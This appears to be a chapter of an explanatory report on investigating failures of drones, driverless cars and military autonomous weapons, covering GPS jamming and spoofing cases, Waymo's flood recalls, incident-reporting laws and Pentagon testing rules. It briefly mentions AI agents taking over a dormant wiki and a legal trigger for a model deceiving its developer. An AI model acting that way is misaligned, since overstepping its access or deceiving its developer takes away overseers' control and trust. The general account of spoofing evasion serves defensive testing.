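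The White Sands drone used unencrypted civilian GPS. The RQ-170 should have been using the encrypted military signal, and Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claims "highly questionable" for that reason. They also found that crashing a drone is much easier than steering one, which requires the attacker to constantly know its true position to within metres. An industry association told a U.S. House subcommittee that the spoofing software had taken four years to write and that spoofing is much harder in real conditions. The association had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but those objections apply more strongly to a stealth aircraft at high altitude.

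The experiment did make it more plausible that Iran could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civilian one, as some experts have suggested. This would work only if the drone's software switched to civilian GPS when it lost the military signal, and the US government knows whether the software did this. Raw receiver data would also help, since EEJournal (2012) reported that another team at White Sands detected the spoofing from short recordings.

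On the public evidence, a malfunction is more probable than a complete takeover, but confidence in that judgement should be low. It is also possible that Iran jammed the control link, which is the easiest part of the engineer's story, and that a defect then stopped the drone from flying home.

### The South Korean crash of 2012

On 10 May 2012, a Schiebel S-100, a 150-kilogram helicopter drone, crashed into its own control van near Incheon in South Korea, killing a Schiebel engineer and injuring the two remote pilots. North Korea had been jamming GPS in the area since 28 April. AIN's *UAV Crash in Korea Linked To GPS Jamming* (2012) reports that the recorders on the drone and in the ground station burned and could not provide data to explain the crash.

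The manufacturer, Schiebel, agreed that the drone had lost GPS but alleged "incorrect handling and omissions" over the several minutes that followed, in a statement quoted by Marks (2012) in *New Scientist:GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash*. It said that the drone's motion sensors allowed a safe recovery without GPS, which can be lost for many reasons, such as tall buildings. By October 2013, sources in South Korea's defence ministry were blaming North Korean jamming. Altair's *Wady południowokoreańskich S-100* (2013) reports that the ministry had analysed the flight and the onboard equipment, and considered the S-100 vulnerable because its motion sensors alone were a poor substitute for GPS. Because the recorders burned, the weight of the ministry's conclusion depends heavily on what data it analysed.

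*Avionics GPS Loss Preceded Fatal Drone Crash*, a repost of the New Scientist article, notes that the jamming was intermittent and that nobody knew whether the jammer was on when the drone crashed. The case for jamming can still be strong without that knowledge. If the jammer ran only a tenth of the time, and a loss of GPS was 50 times likelier while it was on, the odds that it was on when the drone lost GPS would be 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%. Reports of other GPS problems also support jamming. Lemondronor's *GPS loss kicked off fatal drone crash* quotes a report that interference forced a coast guard helicopter to abandon a take-off at nearby Gimpo airport the same day, and that at least four aircraft landing at Incheon had GPS failures.

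Those aircraft did not crash, however, and jamming disrupted more than 600 civilian flights during the campaign. Jamming alone was evidently not enough to destroy an aircraft. Something about this drone or its crew also mattered, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which. Motion sensors drift, and with the acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared used earlier, the estimated position would be off by more than 2 kilometres after five minutes. The S-100 may have had much better sensors. But even with poor ones, a drone may stay level, allowing a pilot who can see it to land it by hand, so Schiebel and the ministry could both have been partly right.

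A later loss strengthens the case for a weakness in the S-100. RNT Foundation's *North Korean GPS jamming caused military drone crash* (2025) relays an NK News report that another South Korean S-100 fell into the sea near the maritime border in April 2024, and that a lawmaker attributed the crash to jamming. Both losses involved the same model in a jammed region, as one would expect if jamming exposes a weakness in the drone, but two cases are very few. Investigators would learn more from the hours that S-100s have flown under jamming without loss, and from how other drones fared in the same places. RNT Foundation argues that a ground-based navigation signal would almost certainly have saved the drone, though it campaigns for such systems.

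### Who gains from an explanation

Official statements are also evidence, and investigators can give them likelihood ratios. The ratio depends on what the speaker has to lose by making the statement. If a government would blame an enemy after 90% of real attacks and 60% of ordinary faults, its accusation has a ratio of 1.5 and would raise an even chance of an attack to 60%. If a manufacturer would admit a defect in 30% of the crashes a defect caused and 1% of the others, its admission has a ratio of 30 and would raise an even chance of a defect to 97%.

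Blaming an enemy can protect the people who bought or maintained the machine and help a ministry win money for new equipment. Blaming a fault can hide a weakness from the enemy, deny it a success, and spare the government from having to respond. Both sets of motives could have applied to the loss of the RQ-170. The Pentagon denied "hostile activity of any kind" within days. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) pointed out that officials saw no evidence of hacking but that it wasn't clear how they would know. SecurityWeek later reported that the Air Force said it knew the cause, and an anonymous official quoted by the News Tribune was certain that Iran was not responsible but gave no details. These statements may well be true, but they are weak evidence because the government would probably have made them whether or not they were true.

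South Korean officials first attributed the 2024 Heron crash to mechanical failure, and the jamming finding emerged three months later. NK News' *North Korean GPS jamming blamed for crash of South Korean military drone* (2025) says Seoul played down the reports and insisted that its reconnaissance was unaffected. The first explanation could have been concealment or a mistaken early guess. In the gust case, the army investigated itself and found nobody in the army at fault, a result that suited it. But it also passed up an easy chance to blame North Korea, which makes its exclusion of jamming more believable.

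Opponents also claim credit for failures they did not cause, because a captured drone makes good propaganda and the claim may scare off further flights. A useful test is whether the claimant knew something only the attacker could know. The Iranian engineer's remark about matching altitudes fails this test, since anyone could have worked it out from a map after the drone came down. Iran could have passed the test by producing a recording of its transmissions with times that matched the secret American flight data. However, the newspaper said the engineer did not at first know his account would be published, so he may not have been speaking for propaganda.

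Captured parts can look like stronger proof than they are. In January 2026, North Korea displayed a drone that it said it had brought down, and attributed it to the South. The South Korean defence minister replied that the military did not operate that model, according to The Korea Times' *South Korea denies North Korea's drone infiltration claims* (2026). Militarnyi's *North Korea Announced the Neutralization of a South Korean UAV* identified a common open-source autopilot board and a memory card among the parts. Civilians can buy both, so the parts themselves don't establish who flew the drone, let alone what brought it down. Data on the card might, but North Korea holds the card and could have edited the data.

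### Writing the finding

A finding should give the probability that the explanation is correct and, separately, a level of confidence that reflects how good the evidence behind that estimate is. A 64% estimate could come from guessed figures or from 2,000 recorded losses, but one new document could completely change the estimate based on guesses. Terms such as "likely" also need definitions, since readers interpret them very differently. The delivery company might define "roughly even" as 40% to 60%, "likely" as 60% to 90%, and "almost certain" as above 95%.

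Investigators should judge each link in the chain separately, because a single verdict of "jamming" or "pilot error" would hide the places where the evidence is thin. For the South Korean crash, a finding based on the public record might look like this:

| Statement | Probability | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone lost GPS minutes before it crashed | Almost certain | Moderate: the maker and the ministry agree, but the recorders burned | A surviving log with a valid position |
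| North Korean jamming caused the loss of GPS | Likely | Moderate: other aircraft had trouble that day | Radio-monitoring records for those minutes |
| Correct handling would have prevented the crash | Roughly even | Low: the main source is the manufacturer | The pilots' accounts; test flights of the same model without GPS |

The probabilities need not add up to 100%, because all three statements can be true at once. The finding should also list the causes that investigators have not excluded, which here include a broken receiver and a defect in the drone's backup navigation. If investigators divide 100% among rival explanations, they should reserve a few percentage points for an explanation nobody has thought of.

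"Undetermined" is an acceptable finding if it comes with the facts the investigators did establish. In August 2011, the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk communications drone over Afghanistan. Its investigation board could not identify a clear cause, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports. But the board did find that the controller had lost every data link several hours into the mission and had followed the correct procedures. The finding about procedures matters because it gives the Air Force no reason to retrain the controller.

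An early statement needs the same care, because people tend to remember it. After the first Heron crash, officials could have said that they had not identified the cause, that mechanical failure was their leading explanation, and that they had not ruled out jamming. They would then have had nothing to retract in February. Each version of a finding should carry a date and list the evidence available at the time, so later readers can tell whether new evidence or outside pressure changed the conclusion.

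## Turning findings into design changes

Whatever investigators conclude about the crashed delivery drone, the other 399 still fly with the same receivers and software. The company has to choose a change that suits the cause, test it and install it without creating a new problem.

### Remedies for each cause

| Cause | Main change | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Repair or redesign the defective part | Look for the same defect in other machines and in products that share the part or code |
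| Adversary manipulation | Add a countermeasure | Limit who learns how it works; search old logs for attacks that nobody noticed |
| Changed operating conditions | Narrow the operational design domain, collect new training data or add a sensor | Find out where else the same conditions occur |
| Operator action | Change the controls, alerts or training | Check whether other operators make the same mistake |

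Secrecy about a design change matters only when an attack caused the failure. If the company announces that its drones now check satellite positions against motion-sensor data, a spoofer learns to shift the false position more slowly to avoid detection. But other operators using the same receiver remain exposed until someone warns them. The company could tell them and the receiver's maker about the weakness without revealing its detection thresholds.

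A changed environment sometimes calls for new information rather than new hardware. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left some of Waymo's driverless taxis blocking streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's existing approach had worked in smaller outages, and that it was updating the whole fleet to give each car specific information about power cuts.

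### While the cause is unknown

The company can't leave the fleet unchanged for months while investigators work, so it needs measures that help under several explanations. Suppose the investigators put the probability of reflections at 50%, spoofing at 30% and a receiver or firmware fault at 20%. New receivers with new firmware would address only the fault, so they have at best a 20% chance of solving the problem. A sensor that measures the distance to nearby walls and stops the drone would help in all three cases, because it doesn't depend on the satellite position. Fitting it may take months, so the company should first move flights away from tall buildings, which it can do the same day.

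Temporary measures can also destroy information. If the company changes the routes, receivers and firmware in one week and the trouble stops, nobody will know which change helped. It could keep two or three drones in their original state and fly them without parcels, well away from people. Each temporary rule needs a written condition for lifting it, or it may stay in force after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

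### From finding to fix

Once investigators have a cause, the engineers can work through six steps:

1. Reproduce the failure in a replay with the unchanged software. Otherwise, a later success with the new software proves nothing.
2. Make the failure a permanent test, which engineers call a regression test. They have to define success, for example "the drone stays within 5 metres of its route", and run the test for long enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this.
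3. Change the design, and record which finding the change is meant to address.
4. Rerun the old tests. Software that rejects false positions may also reject true ones after the motion sensors have drifted, and leave the drone lost.
5. Release the change in stages, starting with a few machines, and decide beforehand what result would halt the release.
6. Watch for recurrence, including near misses such as a false position that the new software rejected.

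A staged release can show whether a fix works only if the failure is fairly common. In the earlier fleet example, 4 in every 1,000 harbour flights ended in an emergency landing. If a fix did nothing, the chance of 750 harbour flights without an emergency landing would be 0.996⁷⁵⁰, or about 5%. With a tenth of the harbour's 10,000 monthly flights on the new software, the company would reach 750 flights in about three weeks. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 flights, it would need about 300,000 flights without a failure, or ten months of flying by the whole fleet, so it would have to rely mainly on simulation and deliberate tests.

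### Waymo's flooding failures

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The filing's chronology begins with the 20 April incident.

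The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered up to 3,791 vehicles but did not withdraw the whole fleet from service. Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and wrote that it was still developing the final one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

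On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) cites a weather station that measured 4.27 inches (108 millimetres) of rain in two hours. An empty Waymo got stuck in the water. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports the company's explanation that the flood came before any official flash-flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect.

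Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer, was riding in another Waymo during the storm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her car got stuck three times, first in a flooded church car park. The car then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and later chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out twice.

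By 25 May Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* names Dallas, Austin, Houston and San Antonio among them.

The interim remedy fell short mainly because it did not fix the original defect, which was that the San Antonio car detected the water but failed to stop. The restrictions made such encounters rarer, but they worked only if Waymo knew about a flood before its cars reached it. They could not have helped with a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer the Atlanta newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to one.

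The recall may also have described the problem too narrowly. It covers cars that slow but don't stop for flooded lanes on "higher speed roadways". Knudsen's car got into trouble in a car park, where restrictions on faster roads would not apply. The car also entered one flood without slowing. It may not have detected the water at all, which would be a separate defect, but only the car's logs could confirm that.

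Waymo left the cause blank in the NHTSA filing. The San Antonio car might have underestimated the water's depth, which would require better sensing, or it might have estimated the depth correctly but given too little weight to stopping, which would require a different driving rule. A reader of the filing can't tell which repair to expect.

Same-day restrictions were still a sensible start, since a software repair takes much longer. The weak point was that Waymo carried passengers for a month while relying on weather triggers alone. It could have added a rule that a car must stop before water it can't assess and ask a remote agent for help. In Atlanta, the agents stepped in only after Knudsen's car was in the water.

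Waymo resumed service in Atlanta before the end of May, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). The restrictions had taken hours to put in place, but the return to San Antonio took about five months and came in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists alerts that react faster to heavy rain and software that is better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to everyone in the city in October.

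CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that flooding stopped the service again on 18 November, this time in the San Francisco Bay Area. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars blocking flooded intersections, apparently because they could not or would not drive through water. If the new software made the cars stop more readily, it may have replaced a dangerous failure with a disruptive one. Stopping is much better than floating into a creek, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. The permanent tests should therefore include deep water, where the car must stop, and shallow puddles, where it should continue. They should also check whether the car stops where it would block other vehicles.

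Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. The L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company had been discussing the forecast with the city for several days. Weather restrictions work well with that much notice, which Atlanta did not have.

### The faster cycle in Ukraine

Drone makers in Ukraine can't spend five months on each change, because Russian electronic warfare units adapt to whatever Ukraine fields. Frontline crews often report problems straight to the manufacturer, without waiting for a procurement office. If jamming covers a drone's control frequencies, the maker can switch to others or fit a radio that hops between many. Both armies fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming can't break that link, but the cable adds weight, limits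 range and can snag. Other drones use camera software to navigate without satellites or to follow a target after the radio link fails.

The value of each change depends on how long it takes to introduce and how long it stays effective. Suppose a new radio works for 8 weeks before the other side learns to jam it, and the maker starts on a replacement only then. If the replacement takes 12 weeks, the drones have a working link for 8 weeks out of 20, or 40% of the time. If it takes 4 weeks, they have one for 8 weeks out of 12, or 67%. A maker that develops the next radio while the current one still works could avoid most of the time without a link.

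Changing a design quickly leaves less time for testing. This makes automatic regression tests more useful, because a computer can rerun hundreds of old failures overnight. Frequent changes also leave many versions in use at once. An investigator who doesn't know which version crashed may blame jamming when the cause was a defect that last week's update introduced.

### Ding's case against late feedback

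Most military software has developed far more slowly. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that the way armed forces buy software contributes to accidents. They typically use a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, design the system, build it and then test it. Operators have little say until the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, leaves hazards undiscovered, and makes known hazards hard to remove.

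A missile attack in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates the last problem. A Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. Better contact with the crews might have corrected that assumption. An order to restart the system regularly could have reduced the danger until the fix arrived.

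Ding then examines four cases in detail:

- In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display gave no rate of climb or descent, so operators had to compare successive altitudes themselves. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator during development. He recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.
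- The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved weaknesses in identifying aircraft that were already known from training and testing.
- In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. Investigators criticised its touch-screen steering controls. Crews had been disabling touch screens to avoid accidental rudder changes, and the Navy had not consulted its own specialists in human factors.
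- During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run supplied the program that scheduled flights. When the program struggled with the number of flights, the team consulted its users and made several repairs within 12 hours.

Supporters of normal accidents theory hold that some accidents are unavoidable, however carefully people develop a system, when its parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. The Vincennes case provides some support for this view. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Ding replies that the system should at least have alerted the crew to the change. That is reasonable, but each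 added alert makes a crowded display harder to read.

A third school, which studies high-reliability organisations, puts more weight on training, experience and a willingness to learn from mistakes. The McCain's crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the steering system, so this explanation fits too. Ding accepts that the causes overlap, and argues that the development process often creates the complexity and the burdens on the crew.

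Ding's cases make that plausible but can't show how much safer a better process would be. Three are accidents, and the fourth is a single successful operation in which a software failure would probably have killed fewer people than the accidents did. All four are American. A stronger test would compare accidents per operating hour in systems built with each process. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command and control.

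Investigators can use his argument even if they doubt the wider theory. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Investigators who never examine the developer are unlikely to recommend changes to the system's design.

### Preparing for more than the last failure

Close feedback doesn't guarantee a lasting repair either. Waymo develops its own software, owns all the affected cars and can update them remotely, yet the cars kept entering construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active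 construction. Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the cars in uncertain situations. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered a closed section of another Bay Area freeway in November, and that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company could demonstrate effective corrections. The first remedy may have been too specific to the April events, since a car that recognises a closed ramp may still misread a row of cones. After April, engineers could have varied the signs, cones, lighting and lane layouts and looked for combinations in which the cars still failed.

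An adversary will look for those combinations deliberately. Suppose the delivery company programs its drones to reject a slide of 30 metres in twenty seconds by comparing it with their motion sensor readings. A spoofer can hide the same slide in the sensors' drift by stretching it over a minute. The regression test will still pass, because it contains only the old attack. The company should vary the speed, direction and timing of the false signal, and ask someone who didn't design the countermeasure to try to beat it. A drone that can measure its distance from the wall also has some protection against false signals that nobody tested.

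Broader defences also have drawbacks. Patriot's broad missile criteria contributed to the loss of the Tornado. A drone that stops for every possible obstacle may be unable to deliver parcels. Engineers therefore need to test normal operation as well as attacks, and to limit how many safe flights a new defence may interrupt.

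## Turning findings into rules, reports and doctrine

The delivery company can repair its own drones and warn other operators that use the same receiver, but some of those operators will address the weakness only if an authority requires it.

### Who can require a change

In the United States, a carmaker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. If the company disputes the defect, NHTSA can order a recall. California's motor vehicle department can suspend a driverless-car permit, which takes effect much faster than a recall. NTSB can only make recommendations, which the transport secretary must answer within 90 days but may decline. Its March 2026 request that cars record whether partial automation was on therefore doesn't bind anyone by itself.

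Regulators can also act on a pattern of incidents before anyone has established what caused each one. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars that their vehicles were repeatedly interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. The letter was not binding, but members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards.

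### Four reporting duties

Regulators can find such patterns only if they hear about the incidents. Four laws impose quite different reporting duties. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to driverless cars and cars with partial automation. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models.

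| | US crash order | EU Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Automation was on within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Driverless cars: also tow-aways and lesser property damage | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Same as California |
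| Deadline | 5 days after notice; monthly for lesser damage | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Content | Standard form with software version, whether automation was on, injuries and a narrative | First report may be incomplete; a full report follows | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same four items |
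| In force in December 2026? | Yes, until April 2028 | On paper, with little practical effect yet | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Must the first report give a cause? | No | Only a likely link between the system and the harm | No | No |
| Does an attack count? | Yes, if it leads to a reportable crash | Yes, if it leads to one of the listed harms | Only if it meets the trigger | Only if it meets the trigger |

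None of the four requires investigators to know whether a fault, an attack or changed conditions caused the failure before they report it, which is sensible because working out the cause can take months. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate afterwards, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which helps preserve the failed version.

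What starts a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Under the US order, a company has "notice" as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news report, whether or not it has verified the facts. New York's deadline may start later. CIO Dive describes it as 72 hours from learning of an incident, but according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Under that version, a developer that is slow to make the determination could delay its report for weeks. Under the US order, a company that can't detect its own crashes has nothing to report until someone tells it, as happened to Ford after the San Antonio crash.

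NHTSA used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Companies usually telephoned about the worst crashes anyway. The revision that extended the deadline also ended reports of tow-aways for partly automated cars unless the crash met another criterion, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised. The longer deadline probably does little harm to investigations, but investigators can't include unreported crashes when they look for patterns.

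Lawyers disagree about whether Article 73, the incident-reporting rule, applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for AI in certain products. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers had agreed to postpone. The final text, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 73's date unchanged but delays the rules that define a high-risk system until December 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI built into products. Until then, it is hard to name a system whose provider would clearly have to report.

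Article 73 will not directly cover most of the machines discussed here even after those dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act leaves motor vehicles and civil aviation largely to the laws of those sectors. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The delivery drone's crash and the AI agent's £900 refund would therefore trigger none of the four duties. In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones require a report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days if a flight seriously injures someone or causes more than $500 of damage to other people's property. A crash that only scratched a wall might not have to be reported, even if an attacker had steered the drone into it.

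### Reporting a near miss

In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to report serious incidents "without undue delay". National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the EU did not postpone the rules for these models.

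*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the event did not clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Hennis suggests that a voluntary code OpenAI signed made filing easier, because it states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI was already under public pressure. Its leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before disclosing it, so the case is weak evidence that the code leads to prompt reports.

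The code also tells developers to reassess their safety measures after near misses, which the AI Act doesn't mention. Near misses are especially useful for studying attacks. If a drone detects a false satellite signal and lands safely, its log may contain a better record of the attack than a burned wreck would.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. Public databases partly fill the gap, but their criteria differ. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The drone's safe landing could count under the first but not the second, so totals from the two are not comparable.

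One classification scheme used by the AI Incident Database suits uncertain findings because it labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". An entry for the delivery drone could list the missing cross-check as known and spoofing as potential, and an editor could change the second label if radio recordings turned up. However, Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to all its entries.

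### From a lesson to military doctrine

Armed forces have their own channels for spreading findings. A unit sends the results of its after-action review to a lessons-learned centre, which looks for the same problem elsewhere and proposes changes to training, equipment or doctrine (the written principles that guide how forces fight). NATO calls a problem a "lesson identified" until somebody has made the change and checked that it works, after which it is a "lesson learned". The distinction is useful because a centre usually depends on commanders and the authorities that issue doctrine to order the changes it recommends.

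The Patriot shootdowns show why the final check matters, since similar errors kept appearing in tests after the US Army had changed its training.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. It is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target.

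The directive's definition of a failure includes problems caused by coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. An investigator can therefore record a failure under the directive without first deciding whether the enemy caused it.

Before the military fields a weapon, testers have to show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from an operator.

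Any change to a system after its first operational tests requires new testing. Engineers rerun software tests to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features, and they test any new operating state it creates. A model that the military retrained after a failure would need these tests.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. An approved design needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A weapon could therefore need a new review if investigators find that the enemy has learned to spoof it, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

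The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military needs, and the review does not cover some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot would probably be exempt in its usual role, although the testing rules would still apply. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, reported that nobody had submitted a weapon that required the review in the nine years after the directive appeared. There was therefore no record from which to judge whether the review would catch a dangerous design.

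The directive focuses on prevention. When an unintended engagement happens, the investigation follows the military's general rules for accidents, friendly fire and suspected violations of the law of war. Stumborg and colleagues recommended that autonomous systems record their inputs, actions and outcomes so that the services could share lessons.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further because the Pentagon is adopting AI at what its leaders call "wartime speed". It proposes that vendors document known failure modes before they win a contract, and that people have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. The first proposal would give investigators a list to compare later failures against. The five-second minimum might do little by itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute before they fired at the Tornado, but the information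 on their screen was wrong.

### Britain's published inquiries

Britain is a useful comparison because it often publishes detailed findings about military accidents. The Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the units it examines, can convene a service inquiry. Like other safety investigations, the inquiry doesn't assign blame. Its panel sorts findings into causal factors, contributory factors and other categories, then addresses each recommendation to the holder of a particular post. The published report leaves out sensitive passages.

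One such inquiry examined a Watchkeeper, an army reconnaissance drone, that crashed in Wales in 2018. The drone had run off the runway while landing and automatically begun to climb away for another attempt. The crew cut the engine because they thought it was still on the ground. That finding gives other drone operators a reason to check what their own displays show during an aborted landing, and publishing it gave little help to an enemy.

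The authority's panels, like the NTSB, can recommend changes but can't order them. The American directive and the British practice would complement each other, because the directive has more binding rules on testing before use and the British practice makes it easier for outsiders to learn what went wrong afterwards.

### When a report leaves out the important fact

A report can arrive on time and still mislead the regulator. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

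Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Its staff tried to show regulators the full video the next day but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems interrupted the playback. A law firm hired by Cruise later blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

The missing fact pointed to a second failure with a different cause. The human driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise's software then misclassified the car's own impact as a side impact and pulled the car over. A regulator who knew only about the first collision would have had little reason to examine that software. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and California suspended its permits. Cruise later paid penalties of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case. General Motors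 stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In 2026 NHTSA began an audit of crash reports from Avride, another driverless-car company. Avride had reported no injuries in some crashes where local police recorded them. In other cases, it first reported injuries, then filed updates reporting none. NHTSA will also check whether any reports are missing. The discrepancies could be innocent, since people sometimes notice an injury only after the company's staff have left. But NHTSA uses injuries to help decide how urgently to look at a crash, and a company that leaves out a trip to hospital could end up including the crash in a monthly report instead of reporting it within five days.

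Regulators can catch such omissions by comparing company reports with police, hospital and insurance records.

### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

Tesla submits its reports to NHTSA but withholds important parts from the public. The US order lets companies request confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla requests confidentiality for all three on virtually every report and blacks out 99.9% of its narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

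An outside investigator would most want those three items. The software version could link crashes to a faulty update, the operational design domain could reveal changed conditions, and the narrative could mention an attack or a driver's mistake.

Redacted crash reports can leave the public unable to tell a fault from correct behavior. In two fatal crashes in October 2025, Teslas stopped on busy freeways in Arizona and Florida and other vehicles hit them. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes how Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports by time, place and vehicle. The Florida report confirmed that driver assistance was on and that the car was stationary. The public version doesn't contain enough to tell whether the software braked for an obstacle that wasn't there or the car stopped as designed after the driver fell ill.

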